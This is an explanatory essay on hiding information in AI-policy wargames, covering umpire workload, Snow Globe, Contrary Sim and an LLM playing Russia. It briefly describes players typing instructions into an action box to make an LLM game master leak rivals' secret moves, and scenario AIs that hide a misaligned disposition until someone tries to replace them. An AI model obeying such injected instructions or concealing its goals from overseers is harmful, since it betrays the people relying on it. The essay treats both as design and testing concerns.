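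With secret slips, everyone sits in one room and discusses most things openly, but each team may hand the umpire one written action per round. Every team should hand in a slip each round, even a blank one, as with the AI players' notes in The Endgame. The limit of one action makes a company choose between, say, hiding a training run and stealing a rival's files.

Hiding only one fact takes even less staff and time, and the exercise may lose little if that fact is the model's disposition. The teams can argue openly about tests, treaties and releases because none of them knows the disposition. The umpire's only secret work is to produce the test results. This format can't show whether a laboratory would conceal a bad result, since everyone hears it at the same time.

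The sealed sheets come from hobby wargames. Wargame Developments describes a "hidden set-up", in which a player sketches the position of concealed troops before the game and reveals them when they move or fire. Players can check the sketch if there is a dispute, so they don't need an umpire. A company in an AI exercise could write down how many chips it owns and what its best model can do, seal the sheet, and open it when it first uses the model in public. The sheet goes out of date as the company's chips and models change, so this works best in an exercise that covers a few days.

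All four formats benefit from a full reveal in the debrief, but recounting 72 secret actions at half a minute each takes 36 minutes. It is better to give everyone a copy of the record and use the time to discuss the few secrets that changed somebody's decision.

### What ordinary programs can do

Simple software can do much of the clerical work without AI. A shared form can record the time of each action, send it to the right umpire and deliver the reply to one team only. A few lines of code can roll the dice and keep time. The Naval War College already sets up its computer network so that each team can see different information.

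If copying, delivering and filing take up a third of the umpire's three minutes, such a program reduces the 36 minutes to 24, so one umpire can again finish within a 30-minute round. It may also prevent some leaks if the permissions are set correctly. One wrong setting can expose every message instead of one, so the organisers should log in as each team before play and check for anything that team should not see.

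The remaining time goes on judgement, and designers have started to use large language models for this, which are AI systems that produce text in reply to text.

### Snow Globe and its separate histories

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a free program from the research group IQT Labs. A language model can act as the umpire, as any of the players, or as both, and people can take over any of these roles through a web page. A move goes roughly as follows:

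1. The program keeps a list of what has happened so far, called a history. All the players can share one, or each can have a separate and incomplete one.
2. It sends each player that history and asks what they will do. A simulated player also gets a short description of its character.
3. If several players form a team, a leader combines their answers into one.
4. The umpire's model receives all the plans, with an instruction to weave them into a story of what happens next.
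5. The results become part of the record, and the next move begins.

The separate histories are the useful feature for a closed game, because a language model playing a rival company can't reveal a failed test if it receives no text about the test. Withholding the text is a stronger guarantee than telling the model about the test and instructing it not to mention it.

The umpire's model has no such protection, because it needs everyone's plans to rule on them. If it then writes one account for all the teams, it can easily include a secret. It is safer to separate the ruling from the report. The first request gives the model all the facts and asks only for a ruling on each action and a list of who noticed. Ordinary code then copies to each team's file only the lines that team may have. A second request gives the model just those lines to turn into a readable report. The second step can't leak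 a fact that was left out of its request, but the code still depends on the first step to list the right people.

Hogan and Brennen found two common faults in the model's rulings. It sometimes repeated its text from one move to the next, and it sometimes departed from players' plans, usually by inventing new ones for them. A player in an open game can object that she never ordered an invasion, but in a closed game the invented order may appear only in another team's report. If that team attacks in response, the supposed invader will see no reason for it.

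IQT's researchers regard the software's inventions as mostly a strength, because an umpire has to come up with events that nobody planned. Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction to get such events. That view is right about a riot or a power cut, but wrong about anything the organisers fixed before play, such as the disposition of the AI in the scenario. A control cell that uses such software should store those facts separately and send them with every request for a ruling, so that the software does not have to reconstruct them from a long story.

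Hogan and Brennen estimate that a tabletop exercise about an AI incident takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, while the program finishes in under a minute with a simulated player. They also ran an invented crisis between two countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. War broke out once with two peaceful leaders, 4 times with one aggressive leader and 14 times with two aggressive leaders. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 4 and 14 is hard to explain by chance.

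At this speed, somebody could run the missing comparison of open and closed play in an afternoon, with a shared history in half the runs and separate histories in the rest. Designers could learn something about the software from the result, such as whether separate histories change the story at all. It would be poor evidence about people, because they get bored, worry about looking foolish and notice when the umpire hesitates.

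### Assistants who answer for a fictional world

IQT later worked with the CIA to test Snow Globe as an aid for players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people, each with an AI assistant, planned a response to a crisis between invented countries. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters thought the assistants had helped them or their team reach their goals, and all respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Only four people seem to have replied, because six answers could not produce an average of 4.25 or a share of three-quarters.

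It is also unclear what accuracy means here, because the assistants had only a little background about the invented countries and made up plausible details when players asked for more. With six assistants, two players who asked about the same country's navy could get conflicting answers, just as they could from two umpires improvising their briefings. The organisers could avoid this by saving every new detail to a list shared with all the assistants, but in a closed game that list might reveal one team's private questions to its rivals.

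Only one player, who had much more experience than the others of writing instructions for AI systems, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Most players will probably accept the software's account of the world, much as they accept an umpire's. Some answers ran to more than 1,000 words, and Brennan and colleagues saw that these could overwhelm or discourage people even when the content was useful. Players may miss a fact late in a long report as completely as if the control cell had withheld it.

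### Five teams and an AI game master

In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a language model does all of the umpire's work. Five teams play the US and Chinese governments, two AI companies and a group of allied countries. In each of six rounds, the teams read a public summary, debate openly for two minutes, make private deals for two minutes and then take two minutes to submit one to three secret actions. The model processes all the actions together, updates the public summary and sends each team private feedback.

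A human umpire would need up to 45 minutes for fifteen such actions. The timed parts of a round last six and a half minutes, so players get only 39 minutes in the whole game. Their time becomes the limit, because five teams form ten pairs, and if every pair wanted a private talk, each could have 24 seconds.

Each team also has four private scores from 0 to 100 and a secret objective, which the others learn only at the end, so teams can bluff about how well they are doing. But the scores may reveal more than the designers intended, because after each round a team sees how far each score has changed as a result of everybody's actions. A company that did nothing risky, read nothing alarming in the public summary and still lost eight points can guess that somebody has secretly acted against it. To make such guesses harder, the software could delay part of the change by a round or add a small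 random amount to every score.

The game uses no dice. Contrary Research tells players that the outcome depends on the quality of their strategy, their negotiating and how well they anticipate the other teams. In practice it depends on how the language model rates them on these things, and players can't see its reasons or any odds. A team that writes more persuasively may do better than one with a better plan. The organisers could test for this by submitting the same plan in plain and in polished wording, several times each, and comparing the scores.

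Players can also use the box for their action to give the game master instructions, such as telling it to include the other teams' moves in their feedback. People will try this, if only for fun. Producing the reports in a separate step, as described for Snow Globe, would prevent such instructions from revealing secrets, but they might still sway the ruling.

Software would have a harder task in the AI Futures Project's planned online version of its exercise. It would have to keep the AI's goals hidden for hours while keeping every test result, refusal and accident consistent with them. Contrary's players, however, read at the start that the most advanced AI will turn out to be misaligned unless their actions change the course of events.

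### An adversary with incomplete information

Software can also play one of the teams while people handle the secret information. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and the officers had to work out whether its purpose was civilian, commercial or military. The game covered about 24 hours of the crisis in five turns.

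The organisers deliberately gave both the AI and the attachés incomplete information. This avoided the difficulty that RAND's control cells had in playing third countries, because the AI had only the information the organisers sent it. The organisers could also be certain afterwards what they had sent it, because they recorded everything the AI and the human players produced.

Secrecy still had one problem, which was that the attachés wanted to interpret Russia's intentions, as they would in a real crisis, but found little to interpret. According to Wolfe, the moves made by the AI playing Russia were coherent from turn to turn but did not always lead towards a particular outcome. At one point it proposed an environmental conference hosted by the United Nations, apparently for the sake of completeness. Better intelligence might not have helped the attachés explain this move, because it may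 have had no purpose.

Wolfe recommends fixing a clear objective at the start and letting the game master see it throughout. Each turn, the game master should also get a written account of which alternatives the AI considered and why it rejected them. The opposing players would see none of this during play. An exercise with a simulated AI developer could do the same, so that a company that conceals a test result has a reason the debrief can reveal. The written account is helpful but may not describe what really led to the choice, so the game master should still compare it with what the AI does in later turns.

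### Checking the software before trusting it

None of these trials measured how well a language model keeps secrets as an umpire. Hogan and Brennen studied the effect of the players' characters, Brennan and colleagues asked players whether their assistants were useful, and Wolfe's experts judged whether the AI behaved like Russia. An organiser who wants to rely on such an umpire will have to test it.

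The organisers can run a simple test for leaks. They plant an unusual word in one team's secret action, have the software produce reports for the other teams, and search those reports for the word and for paraphrases of the secret. A few clean runs prove little, because a rate of one leak in a hundred reports would still mean at least one leak in half of all six-round games, as with the careless human staff earlier. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the organisers need about 300 reports without a leak. Some of these should come from late in a long game, when the model has much more text to process.

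Designers can check a language model's consistency by fixing a fact, such as an AI that behaves well until somebody tries to replace it, and asking for the result of the same test at many points in different games. If the test is meant to catch 40 per cent of such AIs, about 40 per cent of the results should be detections. It is safer to let ordinary code draw the result and ask the language model only to describe it.

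Officials who aren't allowed to send a scenario to an outside company can run Snow Globe on an ordinary gaming laptop. But the small model that IQT first used for this often leaned towards diplomacy, even when it was meant to play an aggressive character, and some players found it frustrating. Larger models did better. All the models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but that too needs testing with the scenario in question.

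In a cautious arrangement, the software drafts each ruling and a human umpire approves it. If reading and approving a draft takes one minute, the twelve secret actions take 12 minutes instead of 36. But the umpire has to spot any invented plan or misplaced secret in fluent text, twelve times a round, while players wait. Including a deliberately faulty draft in the rehearsal would show whether the umpire is still reading carefully.
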